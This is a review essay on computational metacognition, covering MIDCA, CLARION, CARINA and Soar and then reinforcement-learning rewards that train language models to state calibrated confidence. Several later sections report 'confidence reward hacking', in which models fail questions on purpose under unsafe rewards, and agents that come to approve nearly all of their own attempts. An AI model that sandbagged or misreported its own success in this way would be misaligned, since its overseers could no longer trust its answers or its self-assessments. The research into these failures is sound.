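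The "dual cycle" in MIDCA's name refers to one cycle for the object level and another for the meta-level, as Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Computational Metacognition*. In the first, the agent perceives the world, interprets what it perceives, evaluates whether it has reached its goals, commits to a goal, plans and acts. The second has corresponding phases, but in it the agent perceives a trace of the first cycle and acts by changing its own goals, knowledge or methods. A complete meta-level cycle runs after every phase of the object-level cycle, while the object level waits. Cox and colleagues concede that under severe time pressure an agent may do better to spend its resources on the task.

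The trace alternates between mental states and mental actions:

s₀, α₁, s₁, α₂, s₂, …, αₙ, sₙ

Each state s lists the current goal, the pending goals, the current plan, the model of the world, any discrepancies, any explanations and the last physical action. Each α is a mental action, such as planning or explaining. A metacognitive expectation is a triple (sᵢ₋₁, αᵢ, sᵢ), which specifies what should be in memory before and after a mental action. For example, if there is a goal in memory before planning, there should be a plan in memory afterwards. Unlike the Loop's robot, MIDCA can have expectations about its own thinking as well as its actions, so it can detect some failures before it acts. However, this expectation only requires that a plan exists, so even a bad plan satisfies it.

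Cox and colleagues illustrate the process with a gardening agent that must kill invasive plants and preserve native ones. The agent sprays an invasive plant with herbicide, and a native plant in the next cell dies. In the agent's model of the world, spraying affects only the target, so the agent cannot explain the death. This failure violates the metacognitive expectation that the Explain step will produce an explanation.

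The meta-level then retrieves a matching pattern. The agent has just sprayed, no other agent is nearby, and a native plant has died, so the agent's knowledge of spraying is probably incomplete. (If another gardener had been spraying next to the plant, the agent could have attributed the death to that gardener, and there would have been no metacognitive failure.) The pattern gives the agent the goal of learning a better model of spraying. A learning algorithm compares examples from failed plans and derives a rule, for instance that spraying a cell also kills anything in the cell to the north. MIDCA adds the rule to its model and returns to gardening.

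To test this, Cox and colleagues compared the metacognitive agent with a standard planning agent on a 10 × 10 grid, with plants in a central area of 36 cells. Each experiment had 2,000 trials, with 100 random gardens for each number of goals from 1 to 20. The ratio of native to invasive plants was 75 to 25 in the first experiment and 60 to 40 in the second.

The metacognitive agent achieved a larger share of its goals in both experiments. In the first, its median was well above the standard agent's with both 10 and 20 goals, and its results varied much less with 20. The gap was smaller in the second experiment because fewer native plants happened to be next to invasive ones and the faulty model did less damage. Even with a perfect model of spraying, an agent could not have achieved every goal, since some invasive plants could not be sprayed without killing a native plant.

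These results show that the complete process works, but they do not isolate the benefit of metacognition. The standard agent could not learn, and it kept removing invasive plants regardless of what stood next to them. An agent with no trace and no meta-level might have done just as well by updating its model of spraying after every unexpected death. Cox and colleagues call a comparison with such an agent "problematic" because they regard deliberate, goal-driven learning as already metacognitive. Their position is coherent, but it leaves out the most useful comparison.

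Dannenhauer and colleagues had already tested MIDCA in 2018, and Nolte and colleagues report that the full system again outperformed a simpler version. Cox and colleagues say that this and other earlier work produced similar results in different domains, but that the earlier publications covered only parts of the meta-level process, such as detecting violated expectations, and made large assumptions about the rest. In the 2021 version, the meta-level still pursued one goal at a time, and in the garden its plan had a single step.

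### Regulating the reasoner and timing it

CLARION, a cognitive architecture that combines symbolic rules with neural-network-style processing, uses its metacognitive subsystem mainly to regulate reasoning as it happens. In *The Double Metareasoning Cycle in the CARINA Metacognitive Architecture*, Caro, Madera-Doval and colleagues describe how this subsystem sets goals, filters information, selects methods of reasoning and learning, and interrupts processes when necessary. It can also adjust learning rates and thresholds, and change how much each kind of processing contributes to a decision. A separate motivational subsystem supplies the needs and motives behind these choices. In one simulation of human reasoning, CLARION used a monitoring buffer to draw conclusions from its own lack of knowledge, much as a person might conclude that a town is small because they have never heard of it. Researchers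 have judged CLARION largely by how closely it reproduces human behaviour, including overconfidence in wrong answers, which an engineer would want to remove.

Caro and colleagues' CARINA architecture keeps a profile of each of its cognitive functions, recording its start and finish times, inputs, outputs, and reasoning trace. It learns how long each function normally takes and treats an unusual run time as an expectation violation. Designers therefore don't have to write these expectations by hand, as they do for the Loop. However, this check misses a wrong answer that a function produces at its usual speed. CARINA also has separate monitoring cycles for reasoning and memory, which run in parallel. When a CARINA agent could not match a Spanish speaker's complaint about thieves to one of the United Nations' development goals, it traced the failure to a word, "ratero", that had no associations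 in its memory. A deeper search found a synonym linked to the goal on peace and justice.

### Who can read a trace

According to these builders, the main advantage of explaining a failure is that the agent can then repair its cause. A general response, such as trying again or asking for help, can get an agent out of trouble, but it leaves the faulty definition or the faulty model of spraying in place. Several builders also hope that traces will make their systems explainable to people. Cox and Ram suggest that a program that explicitly represents its own reasoning could use that representation to explain its reasoning to a user.

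A raw trace does not achieve this. Nolte and colleagues, citing Cox, write that traces are often very hard to understand even for human experts, who need a graphical interface or a system that can explain itself in conversation. This is a judgement from people who have worked with traces, and neither Cox nor the review supports it with an experiment on readers, but Meta-AQUA's design makes it plausible. The diagram of its mistake about the barking dog is so dense that Cox and Ram print a simplified version beside it, and the program diagnoses the error from a pattern that leaves out much of the detail.

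Designers can make traces easier to read by recording less, but they may leave out the step that went wrong. Soar can record a snapshot of its working memory in every processing cycle. Metacat, a program that solves analogy puzzles, keeps a few dozen important events out of hundreds, but publications about it give little detail on how it selects them.

The choice of labels in a trace also matters. Meta-AQUA's trace has entries such as "Memory Retrieval" and "Pose Question", while one of CARINA's is "copySMUtoBCPUinput". Gordon and colleagues argued in 2011 for everyday psychological terms, partly because people already use them to predict and direct one another's behaviour. But a reader may take "Infer" to mean everything it would mean for a person, when it refers only to a specific procedure in a program.

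These traces are hard to read, but they record what the program did, because the program writes each entry as it makes the decision. Nolte and colleagues warn that we cannot assume the same of the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. That text is easy to read, but it may be made up and only resemble a record of thinking.

Meta-AQUA uses the same basic algorithm to explain a puzzling event in a story and a mistake in its own reasoning, with a different set of patterns for each. MIDCA runs through corresponding phases at its cognitive level and its meta-level. Cox and colleagues built MIDCA's meta-level as a separate software module, but they acknowledge that the separation may not be necessary and that metacognition may be an aspect of cognition itself.

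## The case for self-monitoring without a separate module

Laird and colleagues propose a design that MIDCA's builders had allowed as a possibility. They hold that thinking about one's own thinking uses the same machinery as any other thinking and differs only in its subject. An agent that concludes "the refrigerator is full" and an agent that concludes "I struggle with math" have both reasoned from whatever was in working memory, which in the second case included information about the agent itself.

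The argument starts from the Common Model of Cognition, an abstract description of what Soar, ACT-R, Sigma and similar architectures share. In this model, working memory holds the agent's goals and its current picture of the situation, and procedural memory holds its skills. In each cycle, procedural memory selects one action based on the contents of working memory. That action changes working memory, and the next cycle starts from the updated contents. The other modules, such as perception, movement and long-term memory for facts, exchange requests and results with working memory through reserved areas called buffers.

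The original Common Model covered only routine cognition. An agent could reason about a chessboard, but its working memory held nothing about how that reasoning was going. MIDCA and CLARION address this with an added layer. Laird and colleagues would instead put more information into working memory.

### Three additions

One proposal is to give each module an extra buffer that reports its state. The buffer might show that a retrieval failed, that a result is uncertain, or that memory seems to hold an answer it has not returned. In one example, an agent playing the word game Wordle retrieves "tripe" as a possible answer, and the extra buffer for memory shows that the word is uncommon. The agent then searches its memory of past games and finds none with that answer, but the buffer shows that the word is very familiar. Because a rare word that seems familiar was probably an earlier answer, the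 agent discards it.

Another addition is episodic memory, a record of the contents of working memory over time. It serves the same purpose as Meta-AQUA's reasoning trace, but no separate program reads it. The agent retrieves past episodes into working memory and reasons about them as it would about anything else.

The remaining addition is a way to represent hypothetical situations. The agent must apply its ordinary knowledge to them to work out what it would do, without confusing them with the present. *Part V*, the planning chapter of Soar's official tutorial, shows how easily this confusion can arise. A program has a three-gallon jug and a five-gallon jug and must end up with one gallon in the smaller one. To try out a move, it copies its current state. If the copy still points to the original jugs, filling a jug in the hypothetical state also fills it in the program's representation of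 the present. Copying the jugs as well prevents this.

Existing architectures have parts of this design. Soar has a distinct episodic memory, while ACT-R and Sigma provide only some of its functions. Soar and Sigma build hypothetical states into the architecture, whereas in ACT-R programmers mark them by convention.

### From an impasse to a rule

Soar has the most developed version of the mechanism. Its rules propose operators, which are possible physical or mental actions, and express preferences among them. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects an operator. If it cannot, the agent has reached an impasse. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, distinguishes three types:

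- No rule proposes an operator.
- Rules propose several operators, but the preferences conflict or do not settle the choice.
- The agent has selected an operator but makes no progress with it, usually because it does not know how to carry it out. This can also happen when an action simply takes time, and then the agent usually waits.

Soar then opens a new workspace, called a substate, which records the type of impasse and, in a tie, the competing operators. Laird and colleagues give the example of a chess program that has run out of memorised opening moves and has to choose among several possible moves. In the substate, it tries the moves on internal copies of the board, compares the resulting positions and chooses one. The choice ends the impasse, and Soar removes the substate.

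In the jug problem, both jugs start empty, so the program can fill either one, and no rule prefers one to the other. In the substate, it copies the situation, applies one of the operators to the copy and evaluates the result. It gives the operator the highest preference if the result is the goal, and rejects the operator if the result repeats an earlier situation. Most results are neither the goal nor a repeat, so the program continues from the hypothetical situation, meets another tie and opens a substate within the substate. The shortest solution takes four moves: fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and pour until the large one is full.

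Without learning, the program uses the solution only to settle the most recent tie, and has to rediscover it for each of the earlier ones. Soar avoids this through chunking. When a substate produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it to find which facts in the original state the result depended on. It then creates a new rule with those facts as its conditions and the result as its action. The next time the same conditions hold, the rule fires and there is no impasse.

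Every substate uses the same decision procedure, so an agent that gets stuck while reasoning about an impasse can open another substate. Soar also keeps responding to the world while in a substate. In Laird's example, an agent is deciding which of several blocks to move when a person takes away all but one, which removes the tie and ends the substate. In MIDCA, by contrast, the object level waits while the meta-level runs.

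### Ignorance and error

Chunking can also make a mistake permanent. The Soar tutorial shows this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. At one point, the boat is on the right bank with two missionaries and two cannibals. The program works out that sending one missionary across alone would leave the other outnumbered, and it learns to reject any crossing with one missionary. But this rule also excludes sending one missionary with one cannibal, which is safe and leads towards the solution, so the program may stop halfway through the puzzle. To fix this, the tutorial has the programmer rewrite the rule for moving the boat so that chunking picks up the missing condition.

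The tutorial also tries a rule of thumb that favours having more people on the far bank. This speeds up the search when chunking is off but hurts performance when chunking is on, because the program learns from cases where the rule is wrong as well as those where it is right. The tutorial concludes that "chunking is only as good as the problem solving".

An impasse signals that the agent lacks knowledge. If a wrong rule settles the choice, there is no impasse and the agent has no reason to think again. Laird describes a newer version of chunking whose rules are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but that reasoning can still be wrong. The newer rules are also far more general. According to the Soar manual, an arithmetic agent that used to learn 1,263 rules now learns 8. Eight rules are much easier to check, but a mistake in one would affect many more situations.

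An agent can also do a job badly without getting stuck. Laird and colleagues describe a one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator and opens and closes the door for every item. It completes the task, so there is no impasse. Its instructor then tells it to improve. The robot retrieves the episode from memory and detects that it keeps returning to the same situation, because it closes the door and immediately opens it again. It then represents the situation where it has stored one item and others remain, suppresses closing the door, and learns to leave it open in that situation in future.

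The example uses episodic memory and hypothetical states well, and it shows an advantage of the unified view. A person's remark enters working memory like any other perception, so the agent can use it as information about its own performance, although in this example the instructor, not the agent, noticed the problem.

*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on learning from impasses. It describes a recommendation agent, built in Soar, that consults a language model whenever it reaches an impasse. For example, if one rule favours *Dune* for its genre and another favours *The Godfather* for its rating, the agent sends the model a prompt that includes the reason for the impasse, then converts the answer into a new rule. On a standard set of film ratings, the agent's top ten recommendations included the next film a user chose 31% of the time, compared with 29% for the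 same language model alone and 5% for Soar with about 20 hand-written rules and no learning.

With experience, the agent consulted the language model less often, until its calls levelled off at a low rate. When Hu and colleagues switched chunking off, the calls stayed frequent and accuracy fell almost to the language model's level. So learning from impasses helped, although the gain over the model alone was small. Fewer calls do not show that the new rules were good. In one example, the model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* to a user who likes cyberpunk, and the agent derives a rule to propose any item in any genre a user likes, which is broader than the model's answer supports.

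### The price of a single system

The main attraction of the unified view is that the agent can use all its abilities to monitor itself. If it gets better at planning or at learning from examples, it can apply the improvement to its own reasoning.

The agent gives up the ability to inspect its own long-term memory. Laird and colleagues restrict reasoning to what is in working memory, partly for efficiency and partly to stay consistent with neural models of memory. An agent cannot read through its rules to find a faulty one, so it can only set up a real or hypothetical situation and observe its own behavior. Meta-AQUA could check its background knowledge to tell a forgotten fact from one it never had, whereas an agent built on the Common Model would have only a failed retrieval and perhaps a feeling of knowing as evidence.

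Soar's record of its own reasoning is also incomplete. According to Laird, an episode is a snapshot of the top state, which holds the original task. It does not include the substates, where the agent does its metareasoning. An agent could recall what it did after an impasse, but the episode alone would not show how it reached the decision.

The monitor is also not separate from what it monitors, so Hu and colleagues could switch off chunking or remove Soar altogether, but they could not switch off the monitoring alone.

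Even the rule against new modules is less strict than it sounds. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, add a module for metacognitive assessment, linked to one for emotion. Laird and colleagues consider this compatible with their proposal. The two are compatible if the module only supplies an assessment and the agent reasons about it in the usual way, but part of the monitoring then happens in a dedicated component.

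Laird and colleagues report no experiments. Their Wordle, chess and refrigerator examples describe how an agent could work but do not compare a unified agent with a layered one. They also leave open most of the knowledge such an agent would need. For example, the Wordle player has to know that a rare but familiar word is probably an old answer.

### Monitoring as a skill

An agent could acquire some of this knowledge through practice. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, argues that people learn to monitor and control their thinking much as they learn to play tennis or do algebra. The account uses ACT-R and divides learning into three stages. A beginner follows an explicit instruction, such as "notice when your attention drifts and bring it back", retrieving it from memory each time. With practice, the learner builds if-then rules that increasingly bypass this retrieval.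 Eventually the cue triggers the response directly, with little effort or use of working memory.

ACT-R allows a rough estimate of the time this saves. A rule takes about 50 milliseconds to fire, plus any time spent waiting for memory. If retrieving the instruction takes 300 milliseconds, a figure invented for this example, the beginner needs 350 milliseconds to respond and the expert needs 50. Only the expert can then catch a lapse that lasts 200 milliseconds. Conway-Smith suggests that faster rules may explain why trained meditators report noticing brief changes in their mental states. Narrower attention, simpler rules and a faster underlying cycle might also contribute.

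The evidence comes mostly from earlier studies of people. Conway-Smith cites a 2015 experiment by Shin and colleagues in which people practised picking out targets from a rapid stream of images. They improved quickly at first and then more slowly, as people do when learning other skills. In a 2017 study by Ramamurthy and Blaser, people who had practised directing their attention to certain locations kept doing so when nothing in the task prompted them. Both findings fit the theory, but they concern attention to things on a screen, and Conway-Smith acknowledges that they bear on self-monitoring only if it relies on similar processes.

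Conway-Smith has published exploratory computer models of monitoring and control, but the dissertation gives no results from running them. It presents the theory as a set of hypotheses and proposes a test with about 120 adults, who would attend seven sessions over two weeks. One group would practise a metacognitive strategy, while a control group would see the same material without practising. If the theory is right, the first group's reaction times should fall steeply, then level off, and the strategy should come to feel easier.

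For AI, Conway-Smith recommends that easily computed signals, such as low confidence or conflict between possible answers, automatically trigger more computationally intensive checks. MIDCA already divides the work similarly, but its designers fixed the division in advance. In Conway-Smith's account, the agent would learn through practice which checks to make and when.

This kind of monitoring is partly designed and partly learned, because a person writes the original instruction but the agent learns the rules that replace it. In an ACT-R or Soar agent, an engineer could still read those rules. The agent could not, because the Common Model lets it reason about its own thinking only in working memory. The rules are in long-term memory, and the agent would no longer bring the instruction into working memory. As it became better at monitoring itself, it would therefore become less able to examine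 how it did so. A language model can be trained to assess itself without even a written instruction, and it stores what it learns in numerical weights instead of readable rules.

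## The case for training self-assessment into the model

Language models often make errors that the Metacognitive Loop cannot detect, such as stating a false date as fluently as a true one. The loop detects violated expectations, and a designer would need to know the true date to write an expectation that the false one violates. Training also requires known answers, but only while the model is learning. A program compares the model's answers with known solutions and rewards the model when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The trained model can then state its confidence in answers that nobody has checked.

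Training self-assessment into a model doesn't require designers to describe its mistakes in advance. Meta-AQUA needed a pattern for each kind of reasoning failure, whereas a model in training needs only examples of its own successes and failures, and it may learn warning signs that no designer would have listed. Its self-assessment can also, in principle, draw on everything the network represents while it works, which a monitor that sees only outputs can't do. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used agents' internal activity to predict whether they would complete tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, and these predictions were consistently better than those based on surface features of the output. However, the predictors were separate from the agents, and a model may not use the same information when it states its confidence.

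Self-assessment may also improve as the model does, because a model judges its answers with the same abilities it uses to produce them. A rule written for a weak agent stays the same when the agent gets stronger.

### Who directs the learning

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, apply this argument to agents that keep acquiring new skills. Here the object level is learning itself, and the meta-level has three components:

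- *Knowledge* covers what the agent can do, what a task demands and which ways of learning work.
- *Planning* decides what to learn next and how.
- *Evaluation* checks whether the learning is working and revises the plan.

Their example is an athlete who takes up a new sport. She plans drills around her good endurance and poor agility, tracks how many passes succeed, and looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping.

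Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition extrinsic when people decide beforehand how an agent will learn, for example by choosing the practice tasks and the measure of success. They call it intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions as it learns, even if people originally programmed it to do so. They argue that fixed methods fail when the tasks change or when the agent outgrows the method. For example, a method built around checking answers to reasoning problems doesn't help with fine motor skills. As evidence that agents outgrow fixed methods, they cite a 2024 study by Song and colleagues, in which fixed self-improvement loops lost their effect as models became better at producing answers than at checking them. That finding counts against fixed loops, but it also suggests that a model's self-assessment may not keep pace with its other abilities.

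Liu and van der Schaar's best example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It keeps track of its skills, chooses its own next tasks and stores what it learns as short programs. It outperformed versions that followed an outside plan, including one designed by an expert. This supports letting an agent choose what to practise, but it provides little evidence about training a model's weights, because Voyager learns by adding to its memory. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that nobody has systematically compared intrinsic and extrinsic metacognition.

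They also do not want the agent to direct everything. Left alone, it might get stuck in unproductive loops or develop goals that conflict with human values, while constant human supervision would be too slow. In one compromise they describe, people set the goals and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them. This depends on the agent's knowledge of its own abilities, which they concede is unreliable in current models. They suggest that people first train this self-knowledge with labelled examples.

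### Detecting a mistake and making it anyway

An obvious objection to any system that judges its own answers is that if it has the information to recognise a mistake, it should have been able to avoid making it.

People regularly assess their own decisions without outside feedback. Schaeffer (2021), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Metacognition in Minds and Machines*, describes an electrical signal in the brain that peaks 70 to 110 milliseconds after a wrong response, too soon for outside feedback to have caused it. In a pooled analysis of earlier experiments, about half the participants judged their decisions more accurately than their performance on those decisions would predict. One explanation is that the brain has extra information that it uses to judge decisions but not to make them, though this leaves open why it wouldn't use that information for both.

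Schaeffer argues that judging and deciding are separate learning problems, and that judging is easier. The theory builds on actor-critic systems, a standard design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward a given action will bring. Choosing with the critic alone would require rating every possible action, which is impractical when the actions are, say, all the sentences the system could write. The actor avoids this search by learning to produce good actions directly, but it learns more slowly than the critic, so the critic may have learned something that the actor has not.

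In an ordinary actor-critic system, the critic only helps to train the actor. If the actor is about to drive off a cliff and the critic rates this as a terrible idea, Schaeffer points out, the agent still drives off the cliff. Schaeffer's Metacognitive Actor Critic lets the two interact before the agent acts. The actor proposes an action, the critic rates it, and the actor can propose another until the rating is good enough or time runs out. The critic compares two quantities:

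Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the model's estimate of the reward after action a in situation s, and V is its estimate of the reward from that situation in general. If Q is lower than V, the action is probably a mistake.

Schaeffer tested the error detection on a task in which an agent saw two noisy signals and had to pick the real one, with time for only one proposal. The actor was right in 69% of trials. The critic flagged about 24% of all decisions. It caught 48% of the errors, and 62.6% of its flags were right. With only two options, reversing every flagged decision would have corrected about 15% of decisions and spoiled about 9%, raising accuracy from 69% to about 75%, so the agent had useful information that its choices did not reflect.

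The experiment supports only part of the theory. A critic could easily rate two options, so the difficulty of searching through many actions played no role. The test shows that the critic had learned faster than the actor, and more training might have closed the gap. The actor and critic were also separate networks, whereas a language model uses the same weights to answer and to judge. The asymmetry is still plausible in a language model, because substituting a proposed solution into an equation is easier than solving the equation. A model might therefore produce a wrong solution and then correctly give it a low confidence.

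### From asking to rewarding

Early work mostly tested whether language models could assess their own knowledge. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), used two measures. P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that an answer it has proposed is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is its estimate of the probability that it can answer a question, made without considering any particular answer. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, and P(True) gave encouraging results on open-ended tasks. Models trained to predict P(IK) appropriately gave higher estimates when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint, but this ability carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where calibration was worse.

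Since then, reinforcement learning has become the usual way to train models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If the model also states a confidence, q, and its answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p whatever the value of q, so the reward does not train the confidence. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong guess carries no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this encourages overconfident guessing.

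Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome. With z = 1 for a correct answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

R = z − (q − z)²

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². Weighting these by their probabilities gives the expected reward:

E = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

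The last form shows why the method should work. The term (q − p)² is a penalty for misstating the chance of success, and it disappears only when q = p. The model then earns p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Stated confidence | Expected reward, correctness alone | Expected reward, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
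| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The reward also favors the answer most likely to be correct, because p² grows with p. If the model states its confidence accurately, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36, while one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

### Rewards that pay for failure

The reward needs the correctness term because a model can be perfectly calibrated while giving worthless answers. If training rewarded calibration alone, with R = −(q − z)², an accurate confidence in the 60% answer would earn −0.24 on average. The model could earn 0, the highest possible reward, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

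Adding a correctness term does not always prevent this. The logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, has no limit on its penalty for a confident mistake. If it replaces the squared gap, an honest attempt at the 60% answer scores about −0.07, and deliberate failure still scores higher. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for bounded scores like the squared gap, but not for the logarithmic score.

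*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin et al., 2026) calls deliberate failure of this sort "confidence reward hacking" and sets three requirements for a reward that rules it out. The reward must rise with confidence when the answer is correct and fall with confidence when it is wrong. The expected reward must be highest when confidence equals the true chance of success. This maximum must rise with the chance of success, so that the model always gains by trying harder.

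To improve calibration, a designer might multiply the squared gap between confidence and correctness by k. A model that reports its true chance of success, p, then earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 2, a question that the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly earns −0.12, so the model does better by failing on purpose with zero confidence, which earns 0. The reward is safe only if k is at most 1, the value in RLCR. A reward for correctness alone satisfies weaker versions of the requirements, because failing never increases the reward, but the stated confidence doesn't affect it. In experiments on practical datasets, Tan and colleagues confirmed that models exploit unsafe rewards by selectively failing questions, and that safe rewards resist this.

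They also designed safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models tended to lean in the direction the theory predicted. A designer who prefers false alarms to missed errors could use such a reward, but changing that preference later would mean retraining the model.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

To test RLCR, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets that included trivia, mathematics and science.

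The experiments compared RLCR with training for correctness alone. They also tested two separate monitors for the correctness-trained model. One was a classifier, a second full-sized model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, and the other was a simple probe of the first model's internal activity.

| | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
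|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| With a probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR and training for correctness alone produced similar accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1% and 63.0%), and RLCR was slightly more accurate on unfamiliar questions (56.2% against 53.9%). Training for correctness alone made the model's calibration on unfamiliar questions worse than it was before training, when its calibration error was 0.40.

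This is some of the most direct evidence for learned self-monitoring over a separate monitor, because the classifier started from the same base model and required running a second model. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR generalises better because the model can use the same internal representations for answering and judging, but they did not test this against other explanations. When the model stated a confidence without first writing out an analysis of its uncertainty, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

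In mathematics, however, the classifier was better than RLCR at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training on 15,000 problems, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on similar problems, against 0.67 for RLCR, though both had a calibration error of 0.10. RLCR regained a small lead on unfamiliar questions. A version of RLCR that first learned from 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis matched the classifier's AUROC, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

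In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the mathematics training with RLCR on three models and found a similar pattern. On the two models where they also tested a separate confidence estimator, the estimator distinguished right from wrong answers better than RLCR did on mathematics, but worse on unfamiliar questions. RLCR also lowered accuracy in mathematics compared with training for correctness alone, by about 2 percentage points on Qwen2.5-7B, less than 1 on Qwen3-8B and 7 on a version of Llama. On unfamiliar questions, it reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.50 to 0.20, but the model's AUROC was only 0.54. The model had mostly learned to be less confident in general, and its confidence barely helped identify wrong answers.

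In Lee and Lee's own method, the model gives a second confidence score, for its reasoning. The reward falls if the two scores differ when the answer is correct, or if confidence in the reasoning is high when the answer is wrong. This recovered much of the lost accuracy in mathematics and reduced calibration error on unfamiliar questions to between 0.16 and 0.19, but AUROC on those questions did not change for two of the three models. Because the training checks only the answer, high confidence in the reasoning does not guarantee that the reasoning is sound.

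### Agents that use tools

The feedback an agent gets from its tools can make self-assessment easier or harder, depending on the tool. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a small model's average confidence on questions it answered wrongly. On one set of factual questions, this rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 after the model was trained to use a search engine. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.87 after the model was trained to run code. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code produces error messages when something is wrong, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the agent treats having results as having evidence.

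When Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with the RLCR reward, accuracy often collapsed. For the smallest model, it fell from 43.1% to 22.3% on one of the training datasets. The confidence reports scored very well, with a calibration error of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.94, but failure is easy to predict when an agent fails so often. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking.

In theory, RLCR never makes failure the better choice. But the incentive to try is very weak on hard questions. With a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.01 on average and a deliberate failure earns 0, a difference that noisy training could easily miss. Xuan and colleagues therefore guarantee a bonus for being right. A correct answer earns at least 1 at any stated confidence, and a wrong one earns at most 0:

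- correct: 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²]
- wrong: −β₂q²

If both weights are 1, the best confidence is still q = p, but the honest attempt now earns p + p², or 0.11 for the same question. With this reward, the smallest model's accuracy was 45.5% and its calibration error was 0.30, compared with an error of 0.53 after ordinary training. On 1,000 unfamiliar factual questions, calibration error fell in all three models, from 0.61 to 0.19, from 0.44 to 0.15 and from 0.29 to 0.11, with little change in accuracy. Calibration reportedly also improved with a live web search. On hard competition mathematics, calibration error remained above 0.5.

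*Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) studied agents that write database queries, see the results and then mark their final answer as right or wrong. In this setting, training that rewards only correct answers can directly damage self-assessment. The usual algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces everything in the more successful ones. If an agent fails and correctly marks its answer as wrong, training discourages the whole attempt, including the accurate mark. If it succeeds but marks the answer as wrong, training reinforces the mistaken mark.

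Zhu's remedy is to give the agent a small bonus whenever its mark agrees with the outcome, which the training program already has. The bonus is 0.1 for the first two-thirds of training and then zero, so that the last third focuses on the task. In a 7-billion-parameter agent trained on correctness alone, 44.4% of the answers marked "wrong" were in fact right. With the bonus, this fell to 7.7%, and accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.5%.

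Zhu's method mostly removed false alarms. It barely reduced missed errors, which are the greater concern for anyone who relies on such an agent. Of the answers the agent marked as right, 22.4% were wrong, compared with 22.8% without the bonus. In a smaller agent, a constant bonus made nearly every error flag correct, but the flags still covered only 30% of the errors, up from 26%.

The better marks helped the agent improve itself. Zhu continued training the smaller agent with its own marks as the only reward. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points if the agent had first been trained with the calibration bonus and by 0.5 points if it had not. Without the bonus, the agent soon approved nearly all its attempts, so its marks no longer distinguished good ones from bad. This is a modest example of the evaluation that Liu and van der Schaar want agents to perform for themselves.

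### Forecasting the end of a long task

A task with dozens of steps may have many routes to the goal, so it is often unclear whether a single step was correct. What matters is whether the attempt eventually succeeds. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) defines the ideal forecast at each step as the probability of final success given everything that has happened so far. It extends scoring theory to such forecasts, including those for attempts that a step limit cuts short.

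Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to choose an action at every step and state their confidence that the attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, training scored each confidence against the outcome, in most versions by the squared difference between the two. The main test used ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter agent that completed about 20% of them.

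An agent's self-assessment can look better than it is for two reasons. The agent can predict failure just from how long an attempt has run. In two of three environments, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted the outcomes of recorded attempts better than the trained confidence did. An agent can also learn to be pessimistic. In the live tests, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but Hathidara attributes much of this to the agent learning how rarely it succeeded.

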